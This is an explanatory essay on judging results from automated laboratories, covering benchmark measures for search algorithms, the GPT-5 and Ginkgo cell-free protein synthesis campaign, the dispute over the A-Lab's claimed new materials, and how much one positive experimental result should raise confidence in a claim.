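To measure what an algorithm contributes, researchers compare it with a simple reference strategy. Random search picks every experiment at random from the allowed range, and grid search works through evenly spaced points. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed these comparisons using two measures:

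acceleration factor = *n*_ref / *n*_alg

enhancement factor = *y*_alg(*n*) / *y*_ref(*n*)

The acceleration factor is *n*_ref/*n*_alg, where *n*_ref and *n*_alg are the numbers of experiments that the reference strategy and the algorithm need to reach the same target. If random search is the reference and takes 60 experiments to reach a certain yield, and the algorithm takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. The enhancement factor is *y*_alg(*n*)/*y*_ref(*n*), where *y*_alg(*n*) and *y*_ref(*n*) are the best results each has found after *n* experiments. If the best yields after 10 experiments are 1.0 for the algorithm and 0.8 for random search, the enhancement factor is 1.25.

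The acceleration factors in the review range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tend to be larger when an experiment has more adjustable variables. With random search, there is an even chance after *n* experiments that the best result lies in the top 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*) of all possible results. Random search therefore needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of a result in the top 1%, and an algorithm six times as fast would need about 12.

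The median mixes several kinds of comparison. Of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, 19 compare an algorithm with random search, and the median of those 19 is 5. The others compare it with grids, human experts or a different algorithm. Most of the comparisons are also retrospective, meaning that the algorithm picks from a table of completed experiments. This avoids the cost of running new experiments, but it restricts the algorithm to those in the table. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated campaign on a model that researchers had fitted to earlier measurements.

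Published benchmarks may also be a selective sample. Only about 40% of the 111 papers on self-driving laboratories that the review found reported a benchmark, and a group whose algorithm did badly has less reason to report one. The factors also usually leave out the preliminary experiments needed to set the allowed ranges.

One study in the review compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the 15th the optimiser was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. This would make sense if experts start with useful knowledge but have trouble keeping track of ten variables at once.

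Enhancement factors usually lie between 1 and 2 when studies compare the measured property itself. Studies that instead count how many good candidates each strategy has found report values as high as 23. The factor typically peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then declines as random search catches up, because the order of experiments hardly matters once a laboratory has sampled enough of the space. Noise slows the search, especially when good results occupy only a small part of the space.

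### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a much larger campaign in which a language model designed the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. All of them are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work.

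The goal was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which works without living cells. It uses lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, which still contain the machinery that makes proteins. Researchers add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with building blocks, energy sources and salts. The test protein, superfolder green fluorescent protein, glows, so a plate reader can measure how much a mixture has made. GPT-5 had to minimise the cost of the ingredients per gram of protein, which is their cost per litre divided by the yield in grams per litre.

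Each round went as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells. A plate held 78 compositions in four wells each, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein.
2. A schema, which is a formal description of what a valid design looks like, rejected designs that broke the rules on layout, replicates, controls or reagent volumes. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.
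3. Software converted the valid designs into instructions for the robots, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written.
4. The robots mixed 20 microlitres in each well, usually left the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured the green light.
5. GPT-5 received the yields, analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates.

People prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. There were six rounds, which the researchers numbered from 0 to 5:

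| Step | Plates | Compositions | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no experimental data and relied on its training |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Web access, analysis tools, a rival group's preprint, fuller data, new DNA and better lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Nothing major |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of selecting designs |

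These compositions add up to 28,008, but Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 for the six steps. The project took six months and used more than 580 plates and about 36,000 compositions. Its cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 that a group led by Michael Jewett had published. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39 for the Jewett group's mixture.

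#### Noise and faulty designs

The measurements were very noisy at first. According to GPT-5's notebook entries, the four wells with the same composition often gave different results, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 40%. Ginkgo's staff then diluted some reagents so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that tended to form solid particles. After these fixes, the median coefficient of variation was 17%, and it was below 30% on 90% of the plates.

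Averaging four wells halves the random error, from 17% to about 8.5%, though the number of replicates a claim needs depends on the size of the effect. The remaining error still matters when picking the best of several thousand mixtures. If all 7,502 compositions in Step 0 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best one look about 30% better than average. The team retested promising mixtures from Step 3, which guards against mistaking luck for a real improvement.

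Two of the 480 plates in the six steps had fundamental design flaws that the team discovered only after running them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the volume of a required buffer to make room for more reagents, so the wells received more than 20 microlitres. (Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* seems to describe this incident as a negative volume of water.) In the other, GPT-5 converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein.

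The combined system's error rate of two in 480 is very low. GPT-5's own error rate can't be calculated from this figure, because the schema had already removed an unreported number of bad designs. The figure also excludes any plates that were feasible but uninformative.

#### Scores from an AI judge

The team also tried to predict which designs were worth running. In Steps 0 to 2, a second language model played the head of a laboratory and scored each valid design and its justification. In Steps 3 and 4, the team stopped scoring designs and accepted any valid one. In Step 5, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written.

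The judge's scores showed no clear relation to success. The best compositions came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4 without any scoring. Smith and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, and the team used the scores to select designs, so the robots may never have tested the worst-scoring ones. Still, the study provides no evidence that an AI judge can replace the experiment.

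### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

The biggest improvement came in Step 3, when GPT-5 got web access, a computer with analysis software, more detailed data and the preprint describing the rival mixture. By then Ginkgo had also switched to a different DNA design and improved the way it prepared lysate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that these changes make the gains hard to attribute. The team could have separated some of the causes with a fairly simple experiment, rerunning the best mixtures from Step 2 with the new DNA and lysate, because any improvement would have been due to the materials alone.

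Before it saw the preprint, GPT-5 had already suggested some of the right changes, including replacing nucleoside triphosphates, the expensive building blocks of RNA, with cheaper monophosphates, which was central to the rival group's savings. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty cites this as an improvement that the model anticipated. The suggestion may have come from older literature, though, since three of the nine earlier mixtures that the rival group compared with its own already used monophosphates.

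According to Buntz, Jewett told Nature that the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own and that it is difficult to know how much his group's published work helped GPT-5. The $422 mixture does have the same main components as Jewett's, but with about 80% less of three monophosphates and guanine in place of the fourth, a substitution his group had already found to work. Jewett nevertheless called the project "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American.

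#### The two most expensive ingredients

GPT-5 did not choose the amount of lysate or DNA, which together account for more than 90% of the cost of the rival mixture. The standard protocol set lysate at 25% of the volume and DNA at 5 nanomolar, while the rival mixture contained 30% lysate and 8.686 nanomolar DNA.

The published figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that about half of the saving per gram came from a lower cost per litre and the rest from the higher yield. A litre of the rival mixture costs $1,676. At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,283, which is $393 less. Reagents other than lysate and DNA cost only $143 per litre of the rival mixture, so at least $250 of that difference must have come from using less lysate and DNA.

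GPT-5's recipes still had to produce a high yield with less lysate and DNA, which may have been difficult. But the rival group had kept the amounts of those two ingredients fixed for much of its search and had mainly tried to make the other reagents cheaper, so it was not competing on total cost. Counting only those other reagents, the cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram, which is a better measure of GPT-5's choices.

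#### No random or Bayesian comparison

Smith and colleagues ran no parallel campaign with random search or Bayesian optimisation, so nobody can calculate an acceleration or enhancement factor for GPT-5. This would have been especially useful in such a large study. The best recipes contain 22 adjustable ingredients between them. If the pattern from the benchmarking review held, the advantage over random search would peak at 220 to 440 compositions, and the team tested tens of thousands. (The review mostly covers problems with ten variables or fewer, so the pattern may not hold.)

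In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, the rival group (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) reports reaching its recipe with 1,231 compositions and about 175 hours of laboratory work. The group combined statistical designs, an active learning program and its own expertise. GPT-5's campaign used about 24 times as many compositions over six steps, and it had the group's results to build on in the last three. The campaign shows that a language model can run a search on this scale, but not that it searches efficiently.

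The best evidence that GPT-5 learned from the data is probably its improvement from Step 0 to Step 1. In Step 1 it found cheaper mixtures with similar yields, even though it tested less than a quarter as many compositions and did not yet have web access, the preprint or the new lysate. The reduction in noise may have contributed. Giving GPT-5 shuffled results in some rounds, as Gupta and colleagues did with other language-model agents, would have been a more direct test.

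### Does the result hold outside the plates?

GPT-5 and the robots did almost all of their work in 384-well plates, but the headline cost comes from 2-millilitre tubes. People tested at least some of the tubes by hand. The container matters because the reaction needs oxygen. The same 20 microlitres have about five times as much surface per unit of volume in a tube as in a 384-well plate, so more oxygen can get in. The table shows the yields in grams per litre, with the standard deviation between replicates:

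| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes | Yield in 96-well plates | Yield in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival mixture, as published | $698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | Not reported | About 0.25 |
| Cheapest GPT-5 mixture | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| Most balanced GPT-5 mixture | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 1.52 ± 0.32 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |

In the plates where GPT-5 ran its search, the cheapest mixture barely outperformed the rival, yielding 0.29 grams per litre compared with 0.25. At its yield, the mixture would cost about $4,400 per gram. Smith and colleagues report that the $430 mixture yielded 188% more than the rival in plates. However, the standard deviation of its yield is more than half the average, and the rival's 0.25 is an estimate from a graph in the other group's paper. The $430 mixture is probably better in plates, but the 188% figure is very imprecise.

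The comparison in tubes also sets new measurements against another group's published value, which can be misleading. Olsen and colleagues remade nine published mixtures in their own laboratory. A mixture with a reported yield of 4.0 grams per litre gave 1.01, and one with a reported 1.3 gave 0.46. Others yielded more than reported, including one that went from 0.7 to 1.11. These differences between laboratories are much larger than the 27% by which GPT-5's mixture beat the rival.

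However, Olsen and colleagues' recipe seems to work consistently across labs. They had it made at three sites, with different people preparing the reagents and lysate, and the yields agreed within about 9%. If it performed equally well at Ginkgo, GPT-5's mixture would still be better. A side-by-side test of both mixtures would settle this, using the same lysate and tubes, and ideally the same amounts of lysate and DNA.

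Making other proteins is a harder test. The team tried to make twelve of them with another of its best mixtures, which had made the green protein for $466 per gram. Six appeared on a gel, a standard way to make proteins visible, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the focus on one protein and one cell-free system among the study's limitations. Olsen and colleagues made more than 20 proteins with their recipe, but they chose different proteins, used other detection methods and adjusted the conditions for some proteins, so the two success rates are not comparable.

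Ginkgo Bioworks now sells a reagent mix from the project as the *CFPS Economy kit*. Its product page advertises over 40% more protein per dollar than the company's standard kit, which is a different comparison from the one with Jewett's mixture. Customers can at least check whether the kit works for the proteins they need.

### Finding a better recipe and testing an explanation

GPT-5 also offered explanations for its results. In Step 5, mixtures with spermidine, a small molecule found in cells, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising nucleic acids and helping ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. Smith and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but say it needs further experiments.

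The data do not show that spermidine caused the difference. GPT-5 chose which mixtures would contain it and may have put it mostly into mixtures that were already promising for other reasons. Olsen and colleagues added spermidine by itself to a minimal mixture and saw no improvement, and the $422 recipe contains none. Spermidine could still help in combination with certain other ingredients. To find out, someone would have to make a range of good and bad mixtures, each in two versions that differ only in whether they contain spermidine. Even a clear benefit would not show whether ribosomes are involved.

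An algorithm that searches for the best recipe is unlikely to choose that experiment. Suppose the best yield so far is 0.70 grams per litre, and the model predicts 0.10 with an uncertainty of 0.05 for a mixture with hardly any buffer. The mixture's expected improvement is almost zero, so Bayesian optimisation would not select it. But if one explanation implies that spermidine would rescue this mixture and another implies that it would not, then this mixture is the one to test.

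A closed loop can also search for explanations with a different scoring rule. The OECD describes robot scientists as choosing experiments "to decide between alternative hypotheses", as Adam did with yeast genes. Under such a rule, an experiment can score highly even if none of its possible outcomes would be useful in itself. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes a score that combines separate terms for prediction, causes, explanation, novelty, cost and risk.

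Li also argues that a successful search by a self-driving laboratory supports only the claim that the laboratory met its target under the stated conditions, and that a general mechanism needs further evidence. For the same reason, a recipe is much easier to verify than an explanation. Anyone with the equipment can mix two recipes and measure which makes more protein per dollar, without knowing why. To check GPT-5's claim about spermidine, they would have to work out what else could have produced the difference and design an experiment that rules it out.

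## Reading the result, and the dispute over the A-Lab

Comparing two recipes for a glowing protein takes little interpretation, because a brighter well contains more protein. It is harder to tell whether a laboratory has made a new solid. The powder left in the crucible could be the intended compound, a known one, unreacted ingredients or a mixture, and a person or a program has to infer what it contains from an instrument's signal. An error at this step can turn a well-run experiment into a false positive, and an automated laboratory can repeat the error dozens of times before anyone looks at the data.

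### What an X-ray pattern shows

The standard method for identifying crystalline powders is powder X-ray diffraction. The instrument shines X-rays of one wavelength on the powder and measures how much radiation comes off at each angle. Atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers, and the waves that successive layers scatter reinforce each other only when

λ = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, and *θ* is half the angle by which the X-rays change direction. Each spacing can produce a peak in the pattern. The peaks' positions depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms are in which positions in that unit, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

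Researchers usually interpret the pattern by Rietveld refinement, which starts from a guess. Someone supplies a crystal structure, or several for a mixture, and the software calculates the pattern that it should produce. The software then adjusts details such as the size of the repeating unit, the proportions of the mixture and the width of the peaks until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

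*R*wp = √[ Σ *w*(*y* − *c*)² / Σ *wy*² ]

where *y* is the measured intensity at each angle, *c* is the calculated intensity, and *w* is a weight that is larger for more precise measurements. A perfect fit gives zero.

A low *R*wp means the supplied structure could have produced the pattern, but another structure might fit just as well. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so swapping them hardly changes any peak. Two metals can also form a solid solution, in which they share positions in variable proportions, and changing the proportions may shift the peaks only slightly. In a mixture, a large peak from one substance can hide a small peak from another.

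The A-Lab dispute is mostly about whether the metals in a crystal are ordered. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two or more metals occupy the same set of positions at random. The framework of atoms is the same in both, so their diffraction patterns can be almost identical. Ordering may add a few small peaks or change the heights of others, and the evidence that a material is new can depend on one of those small peaks.

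### The A-Lab's claim

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The work went as follows:

1. The researchers took targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They chose compounds that should be stable but had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large collection of known structures.
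2. Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan.
3. A neural network compared the scan with simulated patterns of the target and of known substances. The software ran 100 variants of the network and took the most common answer, and the share of variants that agreed served as its confidence.
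4. A second program carried out the Rietveld refinement and estimated how much of the powder was the target.
5. If the target made up half of the powder or less, another algorithm suggested different ingredients or temperatures.

According to the updated supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the researchers trained the refinement program on only eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for lowering *R*wp. They then tested it on three mixtures of two other substances. In the A-Lab it had to fit dozens of unfamiliar compounds, many of them in messy mixtures. When it produced a poor fit, people took over, and if they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target.

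### Four kinds of error

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after publication. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full re-examination, which Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined 43 compounds, including the A-Lab's 41 and two more that people had obtained by reheating samples. In 36 of these, the target supposedly made up more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of those 36.

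| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 | KBaPrWO₆ |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| The compound is correct but already known | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The third error affects two thirds of the claimed successes. Leeman and colleagues were willing to accept that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets, a success rate of 5%. Other researchers had already reported all three, so on a strict definition none of them was new.

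#### One compound in detail

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that people obtained by reheating, shows how the argument works. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock-salt structure, in which the metal atoms sit at the corners and face centres of a cube. In the predicted crystal, nickel is at the corners and magnesium is at the face centres, so layers that are half nickel alternate with layers that contain no nickel.

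This alternation should produce an extra peak. The cube is 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the X-rays have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms. The formula above gives sin *θ* = 1.54/(2 × 4.203), which puts the peak at about 21.1° on the usual scale of 2*θ*. If the metals are disordered, all layers have the same average composition, so waves from neighbouring layers cancel out at this angle and there is no peak.

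The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1°. The structure file that the A-Lab team supplied with its fit also describes a disordered compound, although the team claimed in its paper that the compound was ordered.

Leeman and colleagues then checked whether a known material could explain the data. In a solid solution of the two oxides, the width of the cube should change roughly in proportion to the nickel content, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The measured width implies a nickel share of

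(4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The recipe contained 25% nickel, so the powder was almost certainly an ordinary solid solution of the two oxides. Chemists have studied these solid solutions for decades, and the A-Lab's updated supplement cites a 1992 paper on them.

For other compounds, the X-ray data could not settle the question. Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ differs from a compound reported in the 1980s only in the arrangement of its tin and antimony, which X-rays can barely tell apart. Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern well with the known compound and some tin oxide. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal an ordered structure lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

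The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, so their data were poorer than the original, and they did not have the instrument settings. They say their fits could be improved, and they do not offer a full alternative fit for every compound. In cases like Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, they show only that the evidence for a new material is missing, not that the powder was disordered. But the A-Lab team made the claim, so it was up to them to supply the evidence.

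#### How known materials passed as new

The mistake began before the robots started work. Standard quantum-mechanical calculations need a whole atom at each position, so they cannot easily represent a site that is half magnesium and half nickel. The Materials Project therefore contains only ordered structures. A material that is disordered in reality can appear there as an ordered version that nobody has ever made. That version has no entry in the ICSD, so the A-Lab's filter classified the material as new.

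The researchers' second filter removed compositions that appeared in data extracted from more than 24,000 papers or in a handbook. It still let many known compositions through, perhaps because chemists write the formulas of solid solutions differently. The 1992 paper, for example, describes Mg₃NiO₄ as one member of a series in which the nickel content varies.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement." He added that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what a person could do with its data. That aim is a reasonable defence of the project, but it doesn't establish whether the compounds were new.

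Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in Nature in 2026. They had re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed one further compound because the training data had included it by mistake. The paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%, and its title refers to "inorganic" materials where it once had "novel" ones. The correction explains that the materials were meant to be "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". (These 36 compounds are not the same 36 as in the critique. They exclude the two that people obtained by reheating and include some that made up less than half of the powder.)

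The re-analysis addressed the critics' main complaint. For each pattern, the researchers looked for known substances that could account for the peaks and compared those fits with the target's. They report that in the 36 confirmed cases, only fits that included the target were satisfactory. Reviewers examined this work.

#### Why both sides can describe the same powder differently

The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues count a known disordered version as a failure to make the predicted compound. Many of the 36 confirmations are therefore compatible with the critique.

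In the critics' fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, the powder was 44% barium tin oxide, 21% a known disordered compound of barium, tin and zirconium, and the rest leftover ingredients. The disordered compound has the same composition as the target, so even by the critics' analysis, the A-Lab had made some of what its team would now call the target, but far less than the 50% it was aiming for.

The remaining disagreement is partly about whether atomic order matters. Szymanski and colleagues point out that large computational searches commonly use ordered structures to represent materials that may turn out to be partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues reply that order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The critics have the better argument if the experiment is meant to confirm a prediction, because the calculation described the ordered crystal. But the difference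 may not matter to a chemist who only wants a powder with a certain composition and basic structure.

The critique showed that the original data did not support the claim of 41 new materials, and the correction concedes this. The correction also makes a good case that the A-Lab usually made something close to its target. The A-Lab had no access to published recipes for those targets, so this was a fair test of how well it could plan a synthesis.

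The experiment was a much weaker test of the A-Lab's ability to make something new. The updated supplement cites earlier reports of the same or related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets. Counting the four inconclusive compounds and the two that people obtained by reheating, the A-Lab succeeded with 38 of these 44, but with only four of the 13 targets for which the researchers found no earlier report. Some of the other nine may be impossible to make, which would also explain why nobody had reported them. Even so, the overall success rate is a poor guide to how the A-Lab would do with unfamiliar compounds.

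The best candidates for real discoveries are the four compounds without an earlier report: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Leeman and colleagues dispute all four. They considered the original fits for three of them far too poor to count as evidence. The fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, should have almost the same X-ray pattern as a known nickel phosphate, so X-rays alone cannot show whether the calcium got into the crystal. Measuring each crystal's composition would help, as would an independent attempt to make the compounds.

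### Tests that look only for confirmation

Leeman and colleagues call the underlying fault a positive testing strategy, which means looking for evidence that fits a hypothesis without checking whether another explanation would fit it equally well. If the new compound and a known one should produce the same pattern, observing that pattern gives no reason to prefer the new one. Adam probably made the same mistake with the yeast gene YIL033C.

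A better test starts with a list of other possible products. Suppose a chemist heats elements X, Y and Z, hoping to make XYZ. The product could also be XY, XZ, YZ, another combination such as XY₂Z₄, unreacted starting material or a contaminant. The chemist should try to explain the pattern with these before concluding that the material is new. If a known material fits equally well, the chemist needs a different measurement to support the claim. Neutrons, for example, can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

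The A-Lab did consider some rivals, since its neural network could choose known substances. But the votes of 100 variants of one network are not independent evidence, because all 100 may choose the wrong structure if the correct one is missing from the list of candidates. Replacing an ordered target with a disordered version after a poor fit made matters worse, because it let the prediction stand after it had failed a test.

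A stricter limit on *R*wp would not solve the problem. A slightly wrong peak shape can raise *R*wp as much as a missing peak does, although the wrong shape is usually harmless and the missing peak can refute the whole model. The importance of a peak also depends on the claim. A small peak at 21.1° shows whether Mg₃NiO₄ is ordered, while an impurity peak of the same size might hardly matter. A program that only minimises *R*wp cannot make this distinction, so it can go wrong even when no AI is trying to exploit the measurement.

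### Software that reports rival explanations

Members of the A-Lab group have since built a program, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), that systematically searches for rival explanations of a pattern. It collects known structures made of the elements that could be in the sample and scores how well each one's peaks match the pattern. It penalizes a predicted peak that is missing from the scan five times as heavily as a measured peak that the structure doesn't explain. This makes sense for mixtures, because another substance may produce the unexplained peak, but none can account for a missing one.

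Dara then runs Rietveld refinements on the promising candidates, adding one substance at a time as long as the fit improves enough, up to a default limit of five. It reports all the combinations that fit about equally well. For one sample containing six elements, it found four explanations with *R*wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main substances, but the third differed, such as silicon dioxide or a cobalt aluminium oxide. A program that reported only the lowest *R*wp would have hidden this uncertainty.

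Fei and colleagues compared Dara with Jade, a widely used commercial program, on 20 mixtures of known composition and 20 products of real reactions:

| Test | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures correctly identified, two-minute scans | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Not tested |
| Known mixtures correctly identified, eight-minute scans | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Not tested |
| Reaction products with every peak explained | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

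The first two rows are the stronger evidence, because the researchers had prepared those mixtures and knew what was in them. Nobody knew for certain what the reactions had produced, and the expert had seen Dara's suggestions. An analysis can also explain every peak and still misidentify the substances, as the A-Lab dispute showed.

Dara works from databases of known structures, so when a sample contains a structure missing from them, it either finds no answer or fits the pattern poorly. A poor fit could be a hint that the material is new, but it could also come from a bad scan. Dara also sometimes gives chemically implausible answers, such as metallic lithium or sodium, whose few strong peaks are easy to match but which would react quickly in air.

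#### 1,035 reactions with human checks

People still make the final judgement on the A-Lab's largest recent dataset. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,035 reactions, in which the A-Lab heated every possible pair of 46 common ingredients. The Dara software analysed the X-ray scans first. Two experts then independently rated the fit for each of the 1,351 scans as excellent, good or poor, and a third settled disagreements. Where Dara had chosen the wrong substances, an expert redid the refinement.

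The published files include the raw scans, the alternative fits and a label showing whether each refinement was automated or manual. Other researchers can therefore recheck a verdict without reconstructing the data from a graph, and they can count how often people overruled the software. The dataset also includes failed reactions, which published recipes usually leave out.

In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used the results to test Tammann's rule, an old rule of thumb that two solids start to react at about two thirds of the lower of their melting points in kelvin. They could analyse 1,000 of the 1,035 samples, and only 25.3% of those contained a product made from both ingredients after an hour at roughly the predicted temperature. Slow reactions may have needed more time, and some of the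 other 35 samples had melted or fused and may have reacted too. Still, the rule clearly fails for many pairs.

This question is easier than the one in the 2023 paper. Finding a product that contains elements from both powders is enough to show that they reacted, whether the product is known or new.

Predicting the right temperature is harder. The team built a statistical model from the A-Lab's results and published syntheses, and tested it on 26 reactions whose starting temperatures other experiments had measured directly. The model's average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule, which it was meant to replace. When the team trained the model on the A-Lab's data alone, the error rose to 180 °C.

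## How much one experimental result is worth

A laboratory can run the right experiment, read its instruments correctly and still confirm a false claim, because results vary by chance. How much one positive result should raise confidence in a claim depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how good the test is.

### From a positive result to a probability

Call the prior probability *p*. The power of a test is the probability of a positive result if the claim is true. Its false positive rate, α, is the probability of a positive result if the claim is false. Among all the claims that a laboratory tests, a share *p* × power are true and test positive, and a share (1 − *p*) × α are false and test positive. The probability that a claim is true after a positive test is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

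P(true | positive) = (*p* × power) / (*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × α)

Researchers often aim for a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true before the experiment, a positive result raises that chance to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. More than a third of such positive results would therefore be wrong.

Repeated tests are easier to analyze using odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each positive result multiplies the odds by power/α, which is 16 here. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. One positive raises them to 16 to 9, and a second, independent positive raises them to 256 to 9, a probability of about 97%.

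A negative result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − power)/(1 − α), or about 0.21. If the first test is positive and the second is negative, the claim has about a 27% chance of being true. With these numbers, that is still higher than before the first test, although people often treat a failed replication as a refutation.

The prior matters most when an AI system produces hypotheses in bulk. Suppose it proposes 10,000, of which 1% are true, and a laboratory retests whatever comes out positive:

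| Round | Claims tested | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 2 | 575 | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| 3 | 89 | 51 | 1 | 98% |

Retesting positives takes little extra work, since the second and third rounds add fewer than 700 tests to the original 10,000. But by the end the laboratory has lost almost half of the 100 true claims. Recovering the 20 lost in the first round would mean retesting that round's 9,425 negatives. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research on cancer to a "diagnostic machine" that picks hypotheses for clinical trials, and point out that nobody has established how often it rejects real effects.

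Real tests often have lower power or higher false positive rates than the standard figures. A small experiment can easily have a power of only 20%, in which case a positive result raises a 10% prior only to 31%. If a team measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is significant, the false positive rate rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and a positive result leaves the claim's probability below 30%. In the Chalmers yeast experiments, the control amino acids changed growth too, so counting any significant change as support would hardly have changed the claim's odds.

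### How often published findings survive

Few researchers know the prior probability of the claims in their field, but they can repeat a sample of published experiments and count how many hold up. This checks the whole system, and the results have long been poor. For example, the ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of the nerve disease ALS. Earlier studies had reported benefits in that model, but the institute found no drug that worked. Eight of the compounds had also failed in clinical trials involving thousands of people.

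The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Its organisers hired independent laboratories, used the original materials where they could, and had experts review every protocol before work began. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 158 effects from these replications with the originals.

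For 97 of those effects, the original paper had claimed a positive result and given enough numbers for a full comparison. In the replications, 43% of these were statistically significant in the same direction. About 87% would have been expected if the originals and replications had been measuring the same effects. The median effect shrank by 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations to 0.43. In animal experiments, 12% of effects were significant in the same direction, compared with 54% in the others. Errington, Mathur and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the smaller original effects in animals, since effects shrank by a similar proportion in both groups.

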